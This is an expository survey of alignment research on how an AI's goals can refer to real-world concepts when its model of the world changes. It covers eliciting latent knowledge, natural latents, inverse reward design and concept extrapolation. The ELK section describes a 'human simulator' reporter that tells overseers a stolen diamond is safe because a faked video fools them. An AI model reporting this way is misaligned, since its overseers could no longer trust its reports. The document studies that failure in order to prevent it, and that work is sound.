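Adding quantum worlds to the list of hypotheses would not fix this. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.999 to a quantum world and 0.001 to the giant computer. The quantum world contains no type-6 objects whatever the agent does, so the expected score of an action is

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × (diamond outside the computer)

The agent ranks its actions exactly as if the quantum world had a probability of zero.

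A person would redefine carbon as any atom whose nucleus has six protons. This definition also settles whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, a question that didn't arise under the old definition. According to Arbital, there is no known general formula that would make an agent redefine carbon this way. The designers also can't safely build in today's physics, because physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century and may discover something more fundamental.

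Another proposal restricts the agent to models in a readable language of objects and causes. A program could then search each new model for something that fits a description of carbon, such as an object that has six parts of one kind and six of another and bonds to four similar objects. The search fails if the designers wrongly guess how the model will represent carbon, or if the simplest model in that language is a simulation of another program. The designers could also define diamond as whatever causes pictures labelled "diamond", but several things in the model may fit. The agent could ask its programmers which one they meant, but it would first have to find them in its model, and it may find none if it defines programmers as made of carbon atoms.

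One critic, commenting on Arbital's article, thinks the difficulty comes only from the example, because nobody would build a real system by writing definitions of this kind. The critic argues that an agent that learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same learning process again after its model of physics changed. The critic still considers it a real problem to get an agent to care about anything in the outside world.

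### What human values refer to

Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that the hard part of having an agent learn its goal from people is specifying what it should learn. People's values mostly concern latent variables, which a model infers rather than observes directly. For example, a person infers trees, cars and other people's happiness from the light that reaches their eyes. Yet people care about the actual state of these things, not only their own estimates. They want strangers to be happy even if they will never find out whether the strangers are.

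These two facts are hard to combine. A latent variable is part of someone's model, and it may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that uses this person's model of the world will make bad predictions. If it uses a better model, that model will contain no ghosts, and the person's goal will have no meaning in it.

Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. An AI might show people pictures of possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide in a remote country. People will rank a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but they will miss any genocide the pictures don't show, so the AI may learn that they want genocides to stay out of the news. To rank the AI's actions instead, people would have to predict what the actions would do, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all. Wentworth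 suggests, for example, that a premodern thinker could not have made sense of genetic engineering.

Observing what people do is not enough either. People choose based on their estimates, so an observer cannot tell from their choices how they would value things they are wrong about. The observer also cannot tell how much people value things they cannot affect.

Wentworth thinks there is hope for some concepts. For example, "tree" describes a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others, so a very different mind would also have reason to notice that pattern.

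### Translating or imitating

Even when the machine's model contains the right information, training a system to report it can go wrong. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A neural network called the predictor takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a plan could let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the theft in its calculations, although the video doesn't show it.

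The designers therefore train a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly when people can't tell.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the variables in the predictor that correspond to the diamond's location and converts them into an answer. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, and answers with what a person would conclude from them. Both answer every training question correctly, so the training data don't favor either. If a thief takes the diamond but the video still shows it in place, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that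 it is safe.

Mistakes in the training data favour the wrong reporter. If people label 10,000 situations and a trick deceives them in 50, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches 9,950.

The designers could try to break the tie by penalising some feature of the human simulator other than its answers. Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties and found a possible counterexample to each.

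| What the penalty discourages | Why it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning | In a large enough predictor, the translation is even more complex |
| Computation | The direct translator can reuse work the predictor has done | The training questions may be easy for a simulated person |
| Using the predictor's last steps | The theft appears in the calculations before the final video does | The reporter may say "safe" as soon as it is clear that people will believe it |
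| Working with many different predictors | The direct translator depends on the details of one predictor | A human simulator can check for that predictor and give nonsense with any other |

For example, suppose the human simulator takes a million bits to describe for any predictor, and the direct translator takes ten bits to describe for each variable it reads. A penalty on complexity then favours the direct translator only if it reads fewer than 100,000 variables. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation, because they could not rule out a training set on which the direct translator would be much faster.

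The Alignment Research Center later held a prize competition for new ideas. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary when the predictor's internal state varies, since a human simulator gives the same answer to any two situations that look the same on video. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. It picks at random among the situations that a person would consider possible, so its answers vary without being any more accurate.

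These counterexamples show how training could fail, so a direct translator is not guaranteed, but ordinary training might well produce one. Christiano and colleagues do not estimate how often training would fail. They use "ontology identification" for the part of the problem in which the predictor is a probabilistic model that corresponds in some unknown way to the human one. In 2021 they were unsure whether this part was 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

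### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to address an earlier question, whether the machine's model has to contain the human concept at all. If L is a natural latent of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, then the parts are independent given L (mediation), and L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂ (redundancy).

Any other mediating variable M determines L. Given M, the two parts are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. Both equal L, so L is independent of itself given M. This is possible only if L has a single value once M is known, which makes L a function of M.

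The converse also holds. Suppose an agent wants a guarantee that its variable L will be a function of any mediating variable another agent might use. The other agent might use X₁, which is a mediating variable because anyone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. L must then be a function of X₁. By the same argument, L must be a function of X₂, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

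In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Alice draws random green and purple lines. She sends Bob a copy with the purple lines erased, and Bob adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent of the two finished pictures because both pictures show them and have nothing else in common. An observer could instead explain the similarity by remembering all of Alice's picture, but that memory would include the green lines.

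Exact natural latents are rare. One exists only if some feature always has the same value in both parts and the parts are independent once that value is known. Suppose someone flips a coin twice, and its bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two heads and two tails each have a probability of 1/3, and the two mixed results each have a probability of 1/6. Since all four results are possible, a feature of the first flip can always match a feature of the second only if both are constant. Knowing a constant doesn't make the flips independent, because the chance that the second flip is heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if the first is heads. The flips therefore have no exact natural latent, although the coin's bias fully explains why they tend to match.

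More data can make a variable approximately natural. Suppose a fern is equally likely to be healthy or sick, and a robot's sensor gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, independently at each reading. If the robot divides its readings into two equal batches, the fern's health satisfies mediation exactly and redundancy approximately. The error in redundancy is the average uncertainty about the fern's health that remains after seeing one batch. If another agent has a variable that mediates exactly, the theorem says that knowing that variable leaves at most twice that much uncertainty about the fern's health.

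| Readings per batch | Uncertainty after one batch | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 5 | 0.04 bits | 0.09 bits |

Before any readings, the uncertainty about whether the fern is healthy is 1 bit. With one reading per batch, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, but with five, any such agent must have a variable that removes nearly all of that uncertainty.

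These results apply less well to the vault. They assume that both agents make the same predictions about the two parts, whereas the designers use the predictor because it can predict things that people can't. Redundancy also fails in the cases that matter most, since no part of a faked video shows where the diamond is. Even when the theorem applies, it implies only that the human concept is some function of the machine's variables, and the human simulator's answers are also a function of those variables. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post from June 2026, also criticizes the theory for having too few worked examples and for mathematics that is only loosely connected to them.

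### Would success prove too much?

One response to the report by Christiano and colleagues argues that a fully automatic solution would be suspiciously powerful. The argument starts with an "easy set" of cases that people can label perfectly. An automatic method receives these labels and must return a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

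The designers can add the newly answered cases to the easy set, train another predictor, and run the method again. They then combine the reporters so that the answer is "yes" if any of them outputs "yes". The combination never gives a false "yes" because none of its members does. If the method finds at least one new case in every round, it can stop only when it has answered every case correctly.

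Some of those cases will be very strange. Suppose a robotic surgeon replaces a dog with its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog will starve because its body can't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. How to extend "healthy dog" and "diamond" to such cases depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds, but the training labels contained only facts about ordinary cases. The conclusion in the response is that no automatic method could do all this from a narrow set of labels, though the response gives no formal proof.

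Readers objected that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases, and a planner could look for plans under which the diamond is clearly safe. They also objected that the argument begins with questions that have objective answers and ends with cases where the question's meaning is unclear, and that there was never much reason to expect the method to keep working once such cases were included. Finally, they argued that the process could stop early and still be useful, because in many situations a diamond is unambiguously present but no person could tell.

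The reply was that a system needs to understand human values to know when to stop extending a concept. For example, it would have to know that rotating a dog is harmless but mirroring it is not. This argument is somewhat persuasive against a method that extends concepts without limit, but much less so against one that stops at the first sign of ambiguity, even if it stops too soon.

The argument also depends on perfect reporters. If each round has a 1 per cent chance of adding a reporter that gives false answers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the first 100 rounds adds one, so a method with a small error rate might be useful for a single round but worthless after a hundred. The response suggests that a weaker guarantee would lead to the same conclusion, but does not show it.

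### Do trained models share concepts?

If different models tend to form the same concepts, designers have a better chance of finding the concept they intend in a new model. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists some reasons to expect this. Training seems to favour simple representations, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike internally as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

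Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested this on 1,024 images with matching texts. They gave the images to 17 vision models and the texts to 12 language models, making 204 pairs. One way to compare a pair is to find, for each item, the ten others that each model represents most similarly, and measure how much the two sets overlap. If the ten nearest images to a picture of a fern and the ten nearest texts to its description have three items in common, the overlap is 0.3. Unrelated models would average about 0.01.

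Other measures, which compare all the similarities at once, can be misleading. Their scores are higher for models with more numbers in each representation, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours larger models because they have more layers to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the texts so that they no longer matched the images, then recomputing the best score after each shuffle. If the score for the matched texts and images is 0.30 and 95 per cent of the shuffled scores are below 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.125.

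With this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall similarity. It stayed at about 0.85 when similarity was measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours. More capable language models are therefore closer to vision models in which things they represent as alike, but there is little evidence that their representations match as a whole.

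You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, doubted that the important difference was between neighbours and the whole. For each model in the same 204 pairs, they joined all 1,024 items into the tree with the shortest total link length, then counted how many links the two models' trees shared. This measure covers the whole collection but ignores distances, and it too rose with the models' ability.

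They next gave each shared link or neighbour less weight if its length differed between the two models. With a mild penalty, neighbour agreement kept 85.6 per cent of its original value. Stricter penalties reduced it to 39.2 and then 5.8 per cent, and the results for the tree were similar. Some of this decline is automatic, since the strictest of these penalties cuts a link's weight to less than a thousandth when the lengths differ by 10 per cent. More tellingly, the tendency for agreement to be higher between more capable models also faded as the penalty increased. The models seem to match in which items are related, but not in the distances between them.

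Comparisons with people often use a test in which someone sees three objects and picks the odd one out. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes a large public dataset of 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. People do not always agree, which limits how often any model can match their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts this limit at about 68 per cent, and the language model it tested, LLaMA3-70B, did not reach it.

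Some of the disagreements may be systematic. In examples from *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), most people grouped "cat" with "meow" and "dryer" with "lint", while the language models grouped "cat" with "rat" and "dryer" with "dishwasher". The paper warns that these few examples can't support strong conclusions.

Some agreement with people is unsurprising, because all of this evidence concerns ordinary objects and the language models learned from human-written text. A robot's concept could match its designers' for every fern and beetle in its records and still differ for a lichen whose fungus has died.

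### Locating a single concept

The designers also need to find the concept that the goal refers to. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, one feature would mean "living plant". But each model has its own list of features, and *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that the entries on one list have no predefined link to those on another. *SPARC* (2025) addresses this by learning a single list for several models, including models of images and of text.

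*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested how well such tools isolate concepts the researchers already knew were there. Each feature usually responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Changing a single feature often affected several concepts, even under idealised conditions. So if the robot's designers found a feature that was active whenever a plant was alive, they could not assume that it captured the whole concept, or that a robot acting to increase it would affect nothing else.

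A search can also seem to find the intended concept only because the mapping is too flexible. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which shows that any suitable algorithm can be found in a neural network if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. For example, if every image puts the robot's network into a different state, a table that lists each state as "plant" or "not a plant" can fit any set of labels, including random ones. The mapping therefore has to be simple enough to make predictions about new images, and the designers have to check those predictions.

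They can do this for ferns in ordinary weather. But they have no labels for cases that people can't judge, so a mapping that imitates human judgement will pass every test they can set.

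## Specifying values for kinds nobody considered

Suppose the robot's designers find exactly the part of its model that correctly identifies every living lichen anyone has ever seen. They may still not know whether to count a lichen whose fungus has died and whose alga lives on. Translating their values into the robot's model only carries over views they already hold, and they never formed one about this case. In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the diamond is either in the vault or gone, so an honest report would settle the question. Here, nobody would know how to score the lichen even if the robot's model contained every fact about it and the robot reported them all honestly.

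Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use death as an example in *Concept Extrapolation*. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. This worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always occurred together. As medicine advanced, a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. People now generally define death as brain death, and that definition would have to change too if doctors learned to rebuild brains. Even a careful study of what "death" meant in 1850 would not reveal a settled view about transplant patients.

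### Treating the written goal as evidence

Designers who can't foresee a new kind of object can still make the agent unsure about that kind's value. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed an early method for this, in which the agent treats its written reward function (the "proxy") as evidence about what the designer wanted in the settings the designer had in mind.

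In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, but the robot later meets lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive into it.

The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour on the training map. If the true reward gives each type of terrain a weight, and w is the list of weights, the probability that the designer writes a particular proxy is proportional to

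exp(β × w·φ)

Here φ lists the average number of cells of each type that a robot following the proxy crosses on the training map, and w·φ is the true reward for crossing them. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w.

Suppose the true weights are −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and an unknown x for lava, and Alice's proxy leads the robot across eight cells of dirt and one of grass. The true reward is −8 − 3 + 0 × x = −11, whatever x is. The map has no lava, so every other proxy she could have written also leads to zero lava cells, and x drops out of the calculation. Reading her reward function therefore doesn't change the robot's probabilities for x.

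The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose x is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The short route crosses four cells of dirt and one of lava, and the long one crosses eight cells of dirt. The short route has the better average, −4 against −8. But a planner that maximises the average uses only the mean of x, so it ignores the uncertainty that the method was meant to capture. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot compare worst cases, which are −14 for the short route and −8 for the long one, so it goes round the lava.

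The experiments tested the method on simulated maps, with 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass in training and 5 per cent lava in the test maps. In one version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava. In another, it had two sensors that gave matching readings in training but conflicting ones for lava. In a third, it had no category for lava and received 50 raw numbers for each cell. The fourth used a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target. The agent that treated its reward as evidence drove into lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. Both did worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The version with raw numbers is the most relevant to unknown kinds, because the agent needed no concept of lava, only measurements that differed between lava and everything else.

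Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their agent would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. Their method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, which is the realizability condition again. The rewards in their method are weighted sums of features, and if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum would match what Alice wanted.

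Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, which is scored as zero. The fungicide that saves ten ferns but kills the fungus in 40 lichens gains ten plants overall if a surviving alga counts as a plant, and loses 30 if it doesn't. If a robot scores "don't spray" as zero, the worst case for spraying is −30, so it doesn't spray. If it scores "spray" as zero, not spraying is worth −10 or +30, and the worst case is −10, so it sprays. The researchers tried three reference points, and the average terrain on the training maps worked best. They suspect this was because the test maps were so similar to the training maps, an advantage that would be missing in a new kind of world.

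They expected that asking the designer further questions would be key. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on their work and describes several ways to be cautious, such as taking the worst case for each state or comparing each state with a baseline. Later work still treats a written reward as only a proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy contains no information about the environment the agent will face. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to calibrate how strongly a system selects among a language model's outputs using an imperfect reward. This hedges against errors in the proxy without working out what the designers might have meant.

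### When a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, starts from the concept in the goal rather than from unknown weights. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he calls the breakdown of the features that define a goal "model splintering", and extending the concept beyond that breakdown "concept extrapolation". The agent should notice that features which always went together have separated, list the ways the goal could extend to the new situation, and then act cautiously or ask.

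The robot's records always show a lichen's fungus and alga in the same state, so the robot should notice when its model predicts that a fungicide will separate them. Listing the candidates is harder. The robot could score each lichen as

α × (1 if the alga is alive) + (1 − α) × (1 if the fungus is alive)

and every α from 0 to 1 fits the records perfectly. Spraying changes the total number of plants by 40α − 30, so it is worthwhile only if α is above 0.75.

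Armstrong suggests using unlabelled data to narrow the list. Suppose a program learns to sort images of two zeros from images of two ones, with one digit above the other in each image. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the program could also sort by any single curve. If it is then given many unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, while the parts of each digit stay together. Photographs of lichens with dead fungi could similarly show the robot which features separate in practice, but not which of them the designers care about.

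In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the approach on a video game in which the player runs right, past monsters and lava, to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, it could be anywhere. Their agent recorded images from 50 new levels without receiving any reward, and their algorithm produced two candidate goals. One agent pursued the average of the two. Another pursued the goal that a person picked as correct after looking at one image for each.

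| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, choosing at random between running, jumping and moving down | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of the two candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.7% |

One answer from a person therefore helped considerably, although the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The evidence comes from only one game, and the algorithm is proprietary to the company where Armstrong worked. Averaging also had an advantage here because the player can achieve both goals by fetching the coin and then going right, whereas the robot can't both spray the lichens and leave them alone.

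Designers who foresee the problem can use a simpler remedy, which is to vary the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But designers have to realise that the coin's position might vary, and they can't anticipate variation in a kind of object they haven't considered.

More recent work shows why training data can't replace this foresight. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares a sine curve with a degree-9 polynomial that approximates it. The two differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. For any finite range of data, infinitely many processes agree inside the range but can differ by any amount outside it. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) likewise finds extrapolation ill-posed without assumptions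 about how new cases relate to old ones.

*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, two models whose learned features are equivalent on some combinations of attributes are equivalent on all of them. For example, ten yes-or-no attributes can combine in 1,024 ways. If only single attributes and pairs have effects, and some technical conditions hold, equivalence on the 56 combinations with at most two attributes present guarantees equivalence on all 1,024. The theorem requires that whenever the data include a combination, they also include every smaller combination within it. The robot's lichen records don't meet this requirement, because they include "both alive" and "neither alive" but never one partner alive without the other.

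An agent may also fail to notice when properties it treats as one concept no longer occur together. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), neural networks can extrapolate indefinitely far when they can represent a mechanism exactly, and fail when they can't. The same limit applies to detecting their own errors, so a network can't learn to abstain when a case depends on a distinction it can't represent. If the robot's records have one "alive" field per specimen, training can't make it flag a lichen that is half alive. Its designers could instead build in a rule for abstaining.

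### Whether a right extension exists

Listing candidates and asking for a choice makes sense on any view of what a correct answer would be. But the views differ about whether a correct answer exists and where the robot should look for it.

Putnam (1973) argues in *Meaning and Reference* that whether a word such as "water" applies to a new case depends on facts about the world that speakers may not know. His example is Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a complicated formula, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, nobody on either planet could tell the liquids apart, and a speaker on Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about "water" as their double on Twin Earth. Putnam holds that they still referred to different liquids. When someone points at a glass and calls its contents water, they mean whatever is the same liquid as most of what people around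 them call water, and chemists may need decades to find out what counts as the same. XYZ was therefore never water in the Earth sense, even if people in 1750 would have called it that. Saul Kripke had a similar theory, and Putnam uses Kripke's word "rigid" for terms that refer to the same thing in every possible world where they refer to anything.

This theory would be convenient for the designers, who could point to samples and leave the definition to science, just as Putnam, who can't tell an elm from a beech, relies on experts to know which is which. But the designers had used "lichens" and "plants" for the same specimens without noticing any conflict, and whether the robot should spray depends on which word is in the goal. If the goal is to keep "lichens" alive and the samples are the island's 40 specimens, then a lichen is a partnership between a fungus and an alga, an alga alone is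 not a lichen, and the robot should not spray. If the goal is to keep "plants" alive and most of the samples are ferns, then lichens were never plants, and the robot can kill their fungi to save ten ferns.

The samples can also mislead. Putnam accepts that pointing at a glass of gin by mistake does not make gin count as water, because the definition assumed that the glass held a typical sample. When such an assumption fails, a "fallback" condition applies. The robot's designers assumed that each specimen was a single organism, so they would also need a fallback, but they never wrote one.

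Even a clear answer about reference might not settle what to value. In Putnam (1975), *The meaning of 'meaning'*, the Twin Earth liquid XYZ tastes and quenches thirst like water. An agent whose goal is to give thirsty travellers water would serve them badly there if it refused to give them XYZ.

LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, denies that scientists discover the answers to such questions. He argues that the older word was vague, and that scientists made "whales are mammals" true by refining what the terms meant. Speakers have made different choices about the names of gems, none of them mistaken. Metapsychology's review of the book describes how Chinese speakers extended "jade" from nephrite to a second mineral, jadeite, after a period of debate. People also extended "topaz" from yellow stones to blue ones with basically the same microstructure, but kept "ruby" for red stones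 only.

Boyd (1991) argues that if a kind is important in explanation and prediction, we discover its definition from the causal structure of the world rather than setting it by convention. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's judgement about Twin Earth loses its support without Kripke's stronger claim that kinds have essences. Boyd's argument gives biologists a reason to classify the fungus and the alga separately, because they have different ancestors and respond differently to a fungicide. But the robot's designers didn't choose their goal to help with prediction, so the best category for biology may be the wrong one for them.

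If LaPorte is right about "living lichen", no answer exists until someone chooses one, so the robot can't find it by studying lichens or old records. A robot that chose by itself would be setting part of its own goal.

On a third view, the right extension is the one people would endorse on reflection. Armstrong told AXRP that one can follow a fairly straight line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the men who wrote those words did not intend this. Armstrong doesn't think reflection must lead everyone to the same conclusion. If people forgot about legal equality and built a new principle from their feelings about fairness, that principle might be quite different.

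For the lichen, the designers would start their reflection by asking why they wanted the plants alive. If they wanted to preserve the island's species, every dead fungus is a loss. If they wanted green ground cover, a film of algae might be enough. They may have wanted both and never compared them, in which case their answer might depend on which reason they thought of first. Of the three views, reflection fits the robot's problem best, because it depends on the designers' reasons rather than on the word they used. But it doesn't guarantee a single answer, and the robot can't apply it without consulting the designers or predicting what they would conclude.

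### What each approach costs

Suppose the disease spreads while the robot waits for an answer, so the fungicide will then save only eight ferns. The table shows the change in the number of plants compared with never spraying.

| Approach | If a surviving alga counts | If it doesn't | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution: don't spray | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extrapolation: count the alga, and spray | +10 | −30 | −10 |
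| Asking: wait, then follow the answer | +8 | 0 | +4 |

Asking is better than spraying immediately unless the robot is more than 94 per cent sure that the alga counts. The table leaves out the designers' time and assumes that they answer well, but like the pessimistic agent's mentor, they may not. If they see only a photograph of healthy-looking green film, they may approve something they would reject if they knew the fungus was dead.

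The number of questions the designers must answer depends on how much is new. The earlier forecasts were 31 and about 45 new species among the robot's next 900 insects in the gully, so the designers could answer a question about each new species. If nearly every insect were a new species, they would face almost 900 questions. Ten features that can each be present or absent independently give 1,024 combinations to ask about, although 56 exact answers would be enough if the designers' values depended only on single features and pairs of features.

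When most things are familiar, a robot can usually avoid the rest, for example by going round the lava on a map that is 5 per cent lava. But suppose each cell of a very large square grid has the same independent chance of being new, and the robot can move in four directions. Once more than about 41 per cent of the cells are new, there is almost never a familiar route from one side to the other. A robot that refuses to enter new cells must then stay where it is, which may also be dangerous if its surroundings are changing.

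A cautious agent also has to ignore trivial novelty. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that almost every day, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, is longer than ever before. For any goal, one can invent a version that reverses when the blockchain reaches a certain length, as with Goodman's "grue". Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly, but would ignore such reversals unless there was evidence for them. This relies on human judgement about which differences matter, and an agent in an unfamiliar world may lack that judgement.

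Armstrong would often combine the remaining candidates instead of choosing one, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose there are two candidates, and plan A scores 100 on one and 1 on the other, while plan B scores 30 on both. Plan A has the higher average, but plan B has the higher sum of logarithms, because 30 × 30 is more than 100 × 1. The method fails if two candidates are exact opposites, since any gain on one is a loss on the other.

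If nearly everything is new, extrapolation is the only one of the three approaches that lets the agent keep acting without constant help, but the agent also has the least evidence in such a world about which extension people would accept. People can sometimes limit how many new cases arise. Armstrong notes that human rights have been fairly easy to extend partly because the line between humans and other animals is clear, and that they would be more complicated if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive. One could respond to such borderline cases by drawing the boundary widely or by not creating them. Similarly, the robot could apply the fungicide to one lichen and let its designers examine the result before they decide about the other 39.
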